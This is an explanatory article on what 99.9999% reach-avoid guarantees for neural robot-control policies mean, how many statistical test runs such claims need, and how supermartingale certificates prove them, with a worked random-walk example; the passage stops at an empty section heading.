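# Verifying neural policies at 99.9999% reach-avoid probability: what such thresholds mean and how they are tested

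## What a 99.9999% reach-avoid claim says

A reach-avoid claim states that a controlled system will, with at least a given probability, reach a target region before it enters an unsafe region. Such claims are hard to establish when the controller is a neural network, because nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will act in every situation. Engineers still often use such networks to control autonomous systems, and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) reported computer-checked proofs of reach-avoid claims for neural controllers at probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The meaning of such a figure depends on definitions that are easy to read too much or too little into.

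### The system, the policy and the run

One of the tasks that Badings and colleagues used will serve as the example. A robot moves on a square floor whose two coordinates each run from −1 to 1. It starts in a narrow strip along the left or the right edge and has to reach a small square in the middle. There is an obstacle at the midpoint of the top edge and another at the midpoint of the bottom edge, and the unsafe set consists of the areas around these two points. The state of the system is simply the robot's position. At each time step the controller outputs an action u, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and as long as the robot keeps away from the obstacles its next position is

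x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2·u(t) + 0.05·ω(t).

The last term is noise, where ω(t) is a pair of random numbers between −1 and 1, drawn independently at each step and most likely to be near zero. A full-strength action moves the robot by a tenth of the floor's width in each coordinate, and the noise can shift it by at most a quarter of that distance. Within 0.3 of an obstacle's midpoint, a push towards the obstacle replaces part of the action, and at the midpoint the action has no effect.

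This is an instance of a stochastic system, a system whose next state depends on the current state, the action and random noise. A neural policy, written π, is a neural network that maps the current state to an action. Putting the policy into the system gives the general equation

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)),

where f stands for the rules of motion. The policy has no memory and no randomness of its own, so the same position always produces the same action. Once the starting position is fixed, the noise is the only source of chance, and the probability of success from that position has a definite value, whether or not anyone can calculate it. A run is one execution of the system from an initial state until it succeeds or fails. Runs on this floor can be short: the robot starts 0.7 to 0.8 away from the near side of the target, which is about four steps at full strength.

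### What the specification requires

A reach-avoid specification consists of a target set, an unsafe set and a threshold ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is the required probability. For an initial state x₀, the reach-avoid probability is

Pr(x₀) = P{there is a step t at which x(t) is in the target set, and x(s) is outside the unsafe set for every step s ≤ t}.

The specification holds if Pr(x₀) ≥ ρ for every x₀ in the set of initial states. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses essentially the same definition and calls ρ the "minimally acceptable probability". In its example, a warehouse robot on slippery floors must, with probability at least 0.88, cross from one room to the next without touching the walls.

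The specification requires the policy to meet the threshold from every starting position, not just on average. Suppose that a policy fails once in 10,000 runs from 1% of the starting positions and never from the others. Its failure rate averaged evenly over the starting positions is one in a million, but it does not satisfy the specification at 0.999999, because its probability of success from the bad positions is only 0.9999.

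This worst-case form is useful in practice because such guarantees can be chained. The warehouse robot crosses the building room by room, with a separate neural policy for each leg. If the target area of each leg lies inside the starting area of the next, it does not matter where in that area the robot arrives, and multiplying the bounds for the legs gives a bound for the whole trip. Four legs at 0.88 guarantee only about 0.60, whereas four legs at 0.999999 guarantee 0.999996. Averages over starting positions can't be chained this way, because the first policy might bring the robot mostly to positions where the second does badly.

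The definition has no time limit. A run that reaches the target after four million steps counts as a success just as one that takes four steps does, although the difference matters for a battery-powered robot. A run that never arrives is a failure, even if the robot never hits anything. The failure probability, one minus the reach-avoid probability, is therefore the probability of entering an unsafe area before reaching the target plus the probability of staying safe but never arriving. A 99.9999% claim limits this sum to one in a million but does not specify how it divides. The claim also does not cover what happens after arrival, so a robot that reaches the target and then drives into an obstacle has still succeeded. Time is modeled in discrete steps, and only the robot's positions at those steps count. If it clips the corner of an unsafe area between steps, the run does not register as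 a failure unless the unsafe set includes a margin for this.

The threshold ρ is also a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, not an estimate of it, and the true probability can be much higher. For example, the robot on the square floor could follow a hand-written rule that steers each coordinate towards zero, at full strength until the coordinate is within 0.2 of zero and then by exactly the remaining distance. Noise can undo at most 0.05 of any step, so a coordinate more than 0.2 from zero gets at least 0.15 closer each time. The robot is inside the target after at most six steps, whatever the noise does. It also never gets further from the horizontal midline than 0.6, the largest distance at which it can start, so it avoids both obstacles. The reach-avoid probability of this rule is exactly 1, so it satisfies the specification at 0.8 as well as at 0.999999. Likewise, a proof at 0.999999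 for a neural policy on the same floor is compatible with a true failure probability of one in a million, one in a billion or zero, so a higher proven threshold may be due to a better proof method rather than a safer robot.

### From one run to a fleet

Success probabilities near 1 are easier to compare as failure probabilities, which are proportional to the number of failures. For example, 99.99% and 99.9999% differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the first permits a hundred times as many failures. The table below assumes that a policy fails exactly as often as its threshold permits. The fleet in the table has a thousand robots that each make 100 runs a day, and the last column assumes that a robot works without a break and takes one minute per run.

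| Threshold ρ | Failure probability per run | Expected failures in a million runs | Expected fleet failures per day | Expected failures per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |

At the highest threshold the fleet fails about once every ten days, or about 36 times a year. That rate is presumably acceptable if each failure scrapes a warehouse shelf, but it would be unacceptable if each one injured a hospital patient.

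If runs are independent and each has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million runs will produce one failure on average, but the probability of seeing none is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%. This calculation depends on independence, but the averages in the table do not. If a shared cause makes failures cluster while the rate per run stays the same, the fleet still averages one failure in ten days, with longer stretches without failures and some much worse days.

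### The comparison with aviation

Civil aviation's numerical target for rare failures offers a sense of scale. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, covers what engineers must show about an airliner's systems. Under this guidance, a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the airplane, should have an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less.

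A reach-avoid threshold can be compared with this hourly figure only if the length of a run is known. The FAA normally obtains its hourly figure by dividing the probability of a failure during a typical flight by the flight's mean duration. For a one-minute run with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the same division gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 60,000 times the aviation figure. The regulator classes this rate as "probable", which is acceptable only for minor failure conditions, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. A robot with one-minute runs would need a failure probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per run to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. If each run lasted ten hours instead, one failure in a million runs would mean 10⁻⁷ per hour.

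The factor of 60,000 somewhat overstates the gap, because the aviation figure applies to each failure condition separately. The FAA traces that figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and attributed roughly a tenth of that to the airplane's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. They assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹. A reach-avoid threshold covers every way the modelled run can fail, so it is closer to the 10⁻⁷ total, which the one-minute robot misses by a factor of 600. The aviation figure is also an average over the life of a whole fleet, which is weaker than a bound for every initial state.

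Aviation is stricter than any threshold in another respect. The FAA generally does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient evidence, because such calculations are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. A reach-avoid specification has nothing that corresponds to these requirements. On the square floor, for instance, the noise term is the only thing that can go wrong, because the model does not include failures such as a jammed wheel or a broken sensor.

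### Threshold and confidence level

The threshold is the required probability that a run succeeds. Readers often confuse it with a confidence level, which is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use, partly because both tend to appear as percentages close to 100. If a tester reports a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.999999 with 95% confidence, the tester's method would produce a true bound in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The bound varies from one experiment to the next, while the robot's actual failure probability stays fixed. If the two figures were swapped, to a probability of at least 0.95 with 99.9999% confidence, the method would almost always give a true bound, but the robot might fail in one run out of twenty.

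Whether a 99.9999% claim carries a confidence level depends on how it was reached. One of the two main methods is proof, which Badings and colleagues use. They write down the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise, and a computer checks a certificate, a function on the states whose properties imply the specification. The conclusion has no statistical confidence level because, if the check is correct, it is certain for the system as written down. How well it applies to a physical robot depends on how accurately the equations describe that robot.

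The other method is statistical testing, which means running the policy many times and counting the failures. It needs no equations and can use the physical robot, so it can avoid errors in a model. However, the result always carries a confidence level, and ruling out a smaller failure probability takes more runs. Testing also fits the definition less well than proof does. Testers can't watch a run forever, so they need a cut-off, and the cautious choice is to count every run that exceeds it as a failure. Starting positions are a bigger problem. Runs from randomly chosen positions bound only the average failure probability over those positions. The policy described earlier, with its small patch of bad starting points, would meet a one-in-a-million target on average while violating the specification.

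## How many test runs such a claim would need

The calculation is simplest when every run starts from the same position, because the policy then has a single failure probability p. If the runs are also independent, the chance of any given test result depends only on p and the number of runs n. To show that p is below one in a million, a tester needs enough runs that a policy with p at or above that level would very probably have failed at least once.

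### The zero-failure rule

If each run fails with probability p, the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure probability, and let α be the risk the tester will take of passing a policy that fails more often than that. A confidence level of 95% means α = 0.05. A policy at or above p₀ gets through n runs without a failure with probability at most (1 − p₀)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

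n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀).

For p₀ = 0.000001, the rule gives 2,995,731 runs at 95% confidence and 4,605,168 at 99%, and every run has to succeed. Because ln(1 − p₀) is almost exactly −p₀ when p₀ is small, the 95% figure is close to 3/p₀, which statisticians call the rule of three. Making p₀ ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 50% more runs.

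The same rule gives the bound that a given number of runs supports. After n clean runs, the tester can claim at 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten thousand clean runs support a failure probability of 0.0003, which is a reach-avoid probability of only 99.97%. A hundred clean runs support about 97%. The warehouse robot's threshold of 0.88 would require 24 clean runs.

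### When some runs fail

Once a run has failed, the tester needs a more general formula. The usual choice is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n runs, its upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = α, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. The upper limit is thus the failure probability at which a result this good would have had only an α chance of occurring. With k = 0 a single term remains, and the equation turns back into the zero-failure rule. The lower limit comes from the same equation with "k failures or more". A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% risk between its two ends, so a clean test then needs 3.7 million runs instead of 3.0 million.

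The table shows how many runs it takes to put the upper limit at one in a million.

| Failures seen | Runs needed at 95% confidence | Runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 13.1 million |

Statistical software often uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, which limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to be from the true one. After n runs, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an error of one in a million at 95% confidence, this gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 10⁻¹²), or about 1.8 trillion runs, some 600,000 times the 3 million required by the zero-failure rule. At a million simulated runs per second, testing would take three weeks instead of three seconds.

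Hoeffding's inequality requires far more runs than necessary here because it holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, an event that happens half the time. Such an event has a variance of 1/4, while a one-in-a-million event has a variance of about one in a million, and the inequality doesn't take this difference into account. It is reasonable for coarse estimates, where an error of one percentage point takes 18,445 runs, but making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs.

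### Good policies that fail the test

A test that requires 3 million runs without a failure rejects most policies that are only slightly better than the claimed threshold. A policy that fails once in two million runs is twice as good as the threshold requires, but its chance of passing is (1 − 0.0000005)^2,995,731, or about 22%. A policy that fails once in ten million runs passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would need a failure probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 60 times better than the threshold. A single failure in 3 million runs is therefore weak evidence against a policy, even though it prevents the test from supporting the claim.

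A longer test that tolerates some failures is less likely to reject a policy that is better than the threshold. With 25.5 million runs and up to 17 failures allowed, a policy that fails on average once per million runs still passes only 5% of the time, but a policy that fails half as often passes 90% of the time. This test needs more than eight times as many runs as one that allows no failures.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, which dates from the 1940s, recovers part of that cost by letting the results decide when to stop. The tester compares two hypotheses, here a failure probability of one in two million (good) and one in a million (bad). After n runs with k failures, the result is more probable under the good hypothesis than under the bad one by a factor of roughly

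2^(−k) · e^(n/2,000,000).

Each clean run raises this ratio very slightly, and each failure halves it. For the same error rates as before, the tester accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A policy that never fails passes after 5.8 million runs, and each failure adds 1.4 million runs to that total. If the policy fails four times in the first million runs, the tester rejects it. Wald's formulas give an average of about 15 million runs if the policy is good and 10 million if it is bad, compared with 25.5 million for the fixed test.

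### Statistical model checking

When the system exists as a computer program, it is easy to run many times. Statistical model checking simulates these runs, checks each one against the specification, and applies tests like these to the results. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that the method began as an alternative to ordinary model checking, which has to work through a model's possible states and becomes impractical when there are too many.

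Gros, Hermanns and colleagues adapted the method to neural policies under the name deep statistical model checking. They start from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states of a task, the actions available in each state and the probabilities of what each action leads to. The model doesn't specify which action to take, so at each choice the simulator passes the current state to the network and takes the action the network returns. The runs then vary only by chance, and the simulator can estimate the probability of success from the fraction of runs that succeed. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes their test task, a driving problem in which the car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a boundary wall. Apart from the aim of using few steps, this is a reach-avoid task.

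The simulator treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only the computing time. This is an advantage over proof, which must cover the network's behavior between the tested states. However, the method requires an executable formal model, and its conclusions, like those of a proof, apply to that model.

For a system as small as the square floor, 3 million runs take little computation. The policy networks of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, so computing one action takes about 33,000 multiplications. If a run lasts six steps, 3 million runs take about 600 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card completes in seconds. Importance sampling and splitting, which make simulated failures more frequent and then correct for it, can reduce the number of runs needed. Even a modest batch of runs may expose a faulty proof. The difficulty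 with simulated testing at this level is knowing how well the runs represent the real system.

### What the count takes for granted

Runs from random starting positions bound only the average failure rate, so they can easily miss a small patch of bad positions. Suppose a policy fails once in a thousand runs from one in every ten thousand starting positions, and never from the others. Its failure rate at the bad positions is a thousand times what the specification allows, but it would still pass a 3-million-run test from random starts 74% of the time.

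A tester could repeat the test at many positions instead. If 3,152 randomly chosen positions each produce 3 million clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most one position in a thousand falls below the threshold. That takes 9.4 billion runs, and a small area below the threshold could still remain. Testing only the worst position would be enough if the tester knew which one it was. Otherwise, a claim about all positions needs a limit on how much the success probability can change between neighbouring positions, and this limit has to come from the system's equations.

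The number of runs needed also depends on whether the runs are independent. A simulator that reuses its random numbers repeats old runs without adding evidence, and physical runs on the same afternoon share the same floor, battery and weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependent runs with two unknowns, the probability X that a run fails and the probability Λ that the next run fails after a failure. If each run depends only on the one before it, the probability of n clean runs is about e^(−nX(1−Λ)), compared with about e^(−nX) for independent runs. With Λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts that average ten runs. This makes long clean stretches more common at the same overall failure rate, so the tester needs 30 million clean runs instead of 3 million.

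The tester must also fix the rules before the first run, because the figures in the table above assume a test of planned length. If a failure occurs within the first 3.0 million runs and the tester then extends the test to 4.7 million, where the table allows one failure, the combined procedure passes a policy with a true failure rate of one in a million 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A second extension, to 6.3 million runs with two failures allowed, raises this to 9.4%. Wald's test avoids the problem because its stopping rule is part of the calculation.

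Selecting among policies weakens the claim more. Training usually produces many versions of a network, and a tester will naturally want to test them all and report the one with the best record. If 20 versions all fail just over once in a million runs, the chance that at least one of them completes 3 million clean runs is 64%. The tester can correct for this by testing the winner again with fresh runs, or by dividing α by 20, which raises the requirement to 6.0 million clean runs for each version. Retraining after a failure also resets the count, because the retrained network is a different policy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same rule to autonomous vehicles, where test miles support a reliability claim only if the vehicle drove them with the same version of the software.

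### Runs in the physical world

A physical robot with one-minute runs would need 5.7 years of non-stop operation to complete 3 million runs. The fleet in the earlier example, with a thousand robots each making 100 runs a day, would finish in a month. Physical testing for a target of one failure in a million short runs is expensive but possible if somebody already owns the fleet and failures do little harm. For longer runs or stricter targets, it soon becomes impossible. At the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours, the zero-failure rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

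Safety engineers studied this problem long before neural policies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

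Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. The expected test time is R·K·t/P, where R is the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs per unit of operating time, t the length of the mission and P the acceptable failure probability. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, each taking a tenth of a second to test, needs 1.14 million years of testing. With one input a day and the same time per test, it would need 1.32 years. They considered the exception of little practical use, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually do more computation per input, and because someone also has to check whether each answer is right. A simulated robot on the square floor fits the exception, since a computer can complete a run and check the outcome in far less time than the real run would take.

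Fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation-style target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

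### The ultra-high reliability debate

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian inference, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain and updates a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. For an assessor who starts from ignorance, they derived the probability that a system will survive a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure:

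R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, the probability is one half. So after a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and supporting a claim of a billion-hour median time to failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

An assessor with prior knowledge can claim more, but only as much as that knowledge supports. In their model, the prior has two parameters, a and b, and after t₀ hours of testing without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it. To reach a median of a million hours with a thousand hours of testing, the assessor must start with a median of 999,000 hours, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

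Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available, including testing and proof, could establish reliability at these levels for systems that depend on complex software. They objected that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description rather than to the product itself. One response they discussed was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need the software to be so reliable. The guidelines for British nuclear plants at the time did this by assuming that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 demands on average.

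The 1993 paper became a standard reference, and readers drew different lessons from it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that some practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend certification without numbers, arguing that nobody could supply the numbers anyway. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They held that doubts about a system are naturally a matter of probability, and that finding only weak grounds for confidence is useful information. They also denied having set any universal limit such as 10⁻⁴, because the achievable level depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can gather about it.

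They thought that faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each output is correct. The targets had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a newer reactor design called for 10⁻⁹.

### Driverless miles

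Autonomous cars made the problem familiar outside safety engineering. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

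The lower end of that range follows from the zero-failure rule. According to Fortune (2016), 32,028 people died on American highways in 2013, when people drove about 3 trillion miles. That is one death per 94 million miles. Driving three times this distance, about 280 million miles, without a death would show at 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 440 million miles. Showing that a car is better takes many more miles if the difference is small. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths would have to drive roughly 5 or 6 billion miles to have an even chance of proving that it is any better than human drivers. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged more than 1.3 million miles.

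Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has covered the distance at the lower end. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter. Waymo is far ahead of its competitors. Tesla claimed 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor on board.

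Waymo has driven enough miles to estimate its injury crash rate with useful precision, but not yet its fatal crash rate. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles that is about 182 crashes, which puts the underlying rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles at 95% confidence. If each mile counts as a run, the measured failure probability is below one in a million. Fatal crashes are so much rarer that Waymo doesn't yet have the mileage to report them separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

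Even the injury figure is an average, which matters for a reach-avoid claim. Clubic also describes a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate figures can give too little weight to unusual situations. Waymo also kept updating its software during the several years it took to accumulate the miles, so not all of them count as tests of the current version. And it collected much of this evidence while carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what developers could demonstrate before releasing the cars to the public.

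### What a prior can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's record on the road. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, objected that developers have reasons to expect a vehicle to be safe before it drives its first mile, and that an assessment should use them. Bayesian inference can include those reasons in a prior, but few engineers could defend a complete probability distribution for a failure rate that nobody has measured. The result can also depend heavily on details of the prior chosen for convenience.

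Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes a limited statement, for example that the failure probability is at most ε with probability θ, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that is compatible with it. Suppose that the tester wants to show a failure probability of at most p₀ and sees n clean runs. The least favourable prior places the whole of θ at exactly ε, the value in the permitted range that clean runs support least. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p₀, where a bad policy is hardest to detect. The resulting confidence in the claim is

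θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^n].

This is a degree of belief in the claim itself, unlike the confidence level of a classical test. If p₀ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the number of clean runs needed to raise that belief to 95% depends strongly on θ.

| Prior probability θ that failures are at most one in ten million | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
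| 0.10 | 5.7 million |
| 0.50 | 3.3 million |
| 0.90 | 0.83 million |
| 0.95 | none |

An assessor who is 90% sure of the claim beforehand needs almost three quarters fewer runs than the 3 million required by the zero-failure rule. One who is only 50% sure needs slightly more than 3 million. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% sure and needs no test runs, so the conclusion depends entirely on the starting belief.

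*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a prior chosen in a naive attempt at caution can also produce too much confidence. If the assessor in the third row puts the remaining 10% at a failure probability of one in a thousand, instead of just above one in a million, the bad case becomes a thousand times worse. But 10,000 clean runs almost rule that case out, so the assessor's confidence in the claim rises from 90% to 99.9995%. Under the least favourable prior, the same runs raise it only to 90.1%.

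The method therefore helps people who have good evidence before testing starts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that, with fairly high prior confidence, the method could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the method wrote more cautiously that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

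That justification is hard to find. Developers might point to their earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that this gives little support. If a development method has succeeded in all of n previous projects and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 0.92, which is just enough for the third row of the table. But success here means a failure probability of at most one in ten million, and by the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that would have taken 30 million failure-free runs for each of the ten earlier products.

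## How a certificate proves a bound on the failure probability

A proof at 99.9999% needs a certificate instead of test runs. The certificate, written V, gives every state a nonnegative number, low where runs start and very high in the unsafe set. If this number falls on average while the policy acts, the probability that a run ever reaches the unsafe set is at most the ratio of the low value to the high one. In the same way, a gambler who starts with one pound, never goes into debt and only plays games that lose money on average has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million pounds.

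### The three conditions

Badings and colleagues build on a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. For a specification with threshold ρ, a RASM is a continuous function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

1. Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
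2. Safety condition: V(x) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) at every unsafe state.
3. Expected decrease condition: there is a fixed number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x that lies outside the target and has V(x) < 1/(1−ρ).

At a threshold of 0.999999, the level 1/(1−ρ) is one million. The E in the third condition stands for the average over the noise in a single step. An unlucky step may therefore raise V, even by a lot, as long as V falls on average. Because each condition covers at most one step, a claim with no time limit can be proved by checking single steps, without following any run to its end. V can change in any way once the run enters the target or V exceeds the level, because the proof does not consider the run after that point.

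### From the conditions to the bound

Let x₀ be an initial state, let L = 1/(1−ρ), and let σ be the first step at which the robot, starting from x₀, is in the target or V has reached L. The proof starts by freezing the value of V from step σ on. The frozen value is a supermartingale because the expected decrease condition applies before σ and the value doesn't change afterwards.

The proof then has to show that the run does stop. Each step before σ lowers the expected value by at least ε, and V can't go below zero, so after t steps

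0 ≤ E[V(x(min(t, σ)))] ≤ V(x₀) − ε·E[min(t, σ)].

It follows that E[min(t, σ)] ≤ V(x₀)/ε for every t. The expected number of steps before stopping is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε, which is at most 1/ε, so the probability that a run never stops is zero. This step requires ε > 0. With ε = 0, a robot that never moves would satisfy the condition, because its V stays constant, but it would never reach the target.

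By the optional stopping theorem, the expected value of a nonnegative supermartingale at a stopping time like σ is no higher than its starting value. So E[V(x(σ))] ≤ V(x₀) ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most 1, it can reach L with probability at most 1/L, because otherwise the large values alone would push the average above 1. Hence

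P{V(x(σ)) ≥ L} ≤ 1/L = 1 − ρ.

All other runs, which have a total probability of at least ρ, stopped with V below L, so they must have reached the target. V was below L at every step of these runs, and the safety condition requires V to be at least L in every unsafe state, so they also avoided the unsafe set. Since x₀ could be any initial state, the specification holds.

By the same reasoning, the failure probability from any state x reached later in a run is at most V(x)/L, so V also shows how much the guarantee has weakened after unlucky transitions. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the same pattern of proof, with a frozen supermartingale and a finite expected stopping time, for systems whose state can jump at contacts.

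### A worked example

One example is a walker on the whole numbers from 0 to 8. It starts at 1, and at each step it moves down by one with probability 0.9 or up by one with probability 0.1. The target is 0 and the unsafe state is 8.

The function V(x) = 8^(x−1) is a RASM for this walker. Its value is 1 at the start and 8⁷ = 2,097,152 at the unsafe state. A step down divides V by 8 and a step up multiplies it by 8, so the expected value after one step is

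0.9·V(x)/8 + 0.1·8·V(x) = 0.9125·V(x).

V therefore shrinks by 8.75% per step on average. The smallest average decrease is at position 1, where V = 1, so ε = 0.0875. The failure probability is at most 1/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. This is less than half the 10⁻⁶ allowed, so the walker satisfies the specification at 0.999999. A tester would need 6.3 million runs without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence.

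The walker is simple enough for an exact answer. Let h(x) be the probability of reaching 8 before 0 from position x. Looking one step ahead gives h(x) = 0.9·h(x−1) + 0.1·h(x+1), with h(0) = 0 and h(8) = 1. Both 9^x and any constant satisfy this equation, and the combination with the right end values is

h(x) = (9^x − 1)/(9⁸ − 1).

This is the classical gambler's-ruin formula. From position 1, it gives a true failure probability of 8/43,046,720, which is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 5.4 million. The certificate proves only that this probability is at most one in 2.1 million.

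The proof loses this factor of 2.6 in two places. First, optional stopping bounds the average of V at the moment of stopping by its starting value of 1, but that average is only about 0.51. Second, the Markov bound includes the whole average, although only about 0.39 of it comes from failures, the rare runs that end at 8. The remaining 0.12 or so comes from runs that end at the target, where V is 1/8 rather than zero.

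Other certificates of the form b^(x−1) prove different bounds for the same walker. The last column uses the upper limit of 1/ε on the expected stopping time.

| Base b | Average factor per step | Proven limit on failure probability | Proven limit on average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| 8 | 0.9125 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.4 |
| 8.9 | 0.991 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 113 |

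A steeper certificate gives a lower failure bound but falls more slowly, and at b = 9 it stops falling. The walker takes about 1.25 steps on average regardless of the certificate.

Comparing two systems by their proven bounds can also mislead, because one certificate may be tighter than the other. Suppose a second walker steps up with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1. Its exact failure probability is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about twice that of the first. The function V(x) = (8.08^x − 1)/7.08 is a RASM for the second walker, and it fits more tightly than the first walker's certificate because it is zero at the target. It proves a bound that also rounds to 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. The bound proved for the first walker is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, so someone who saw only the two bounds would pick the second walker, which fails more often.

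### Origins and the first thresholds

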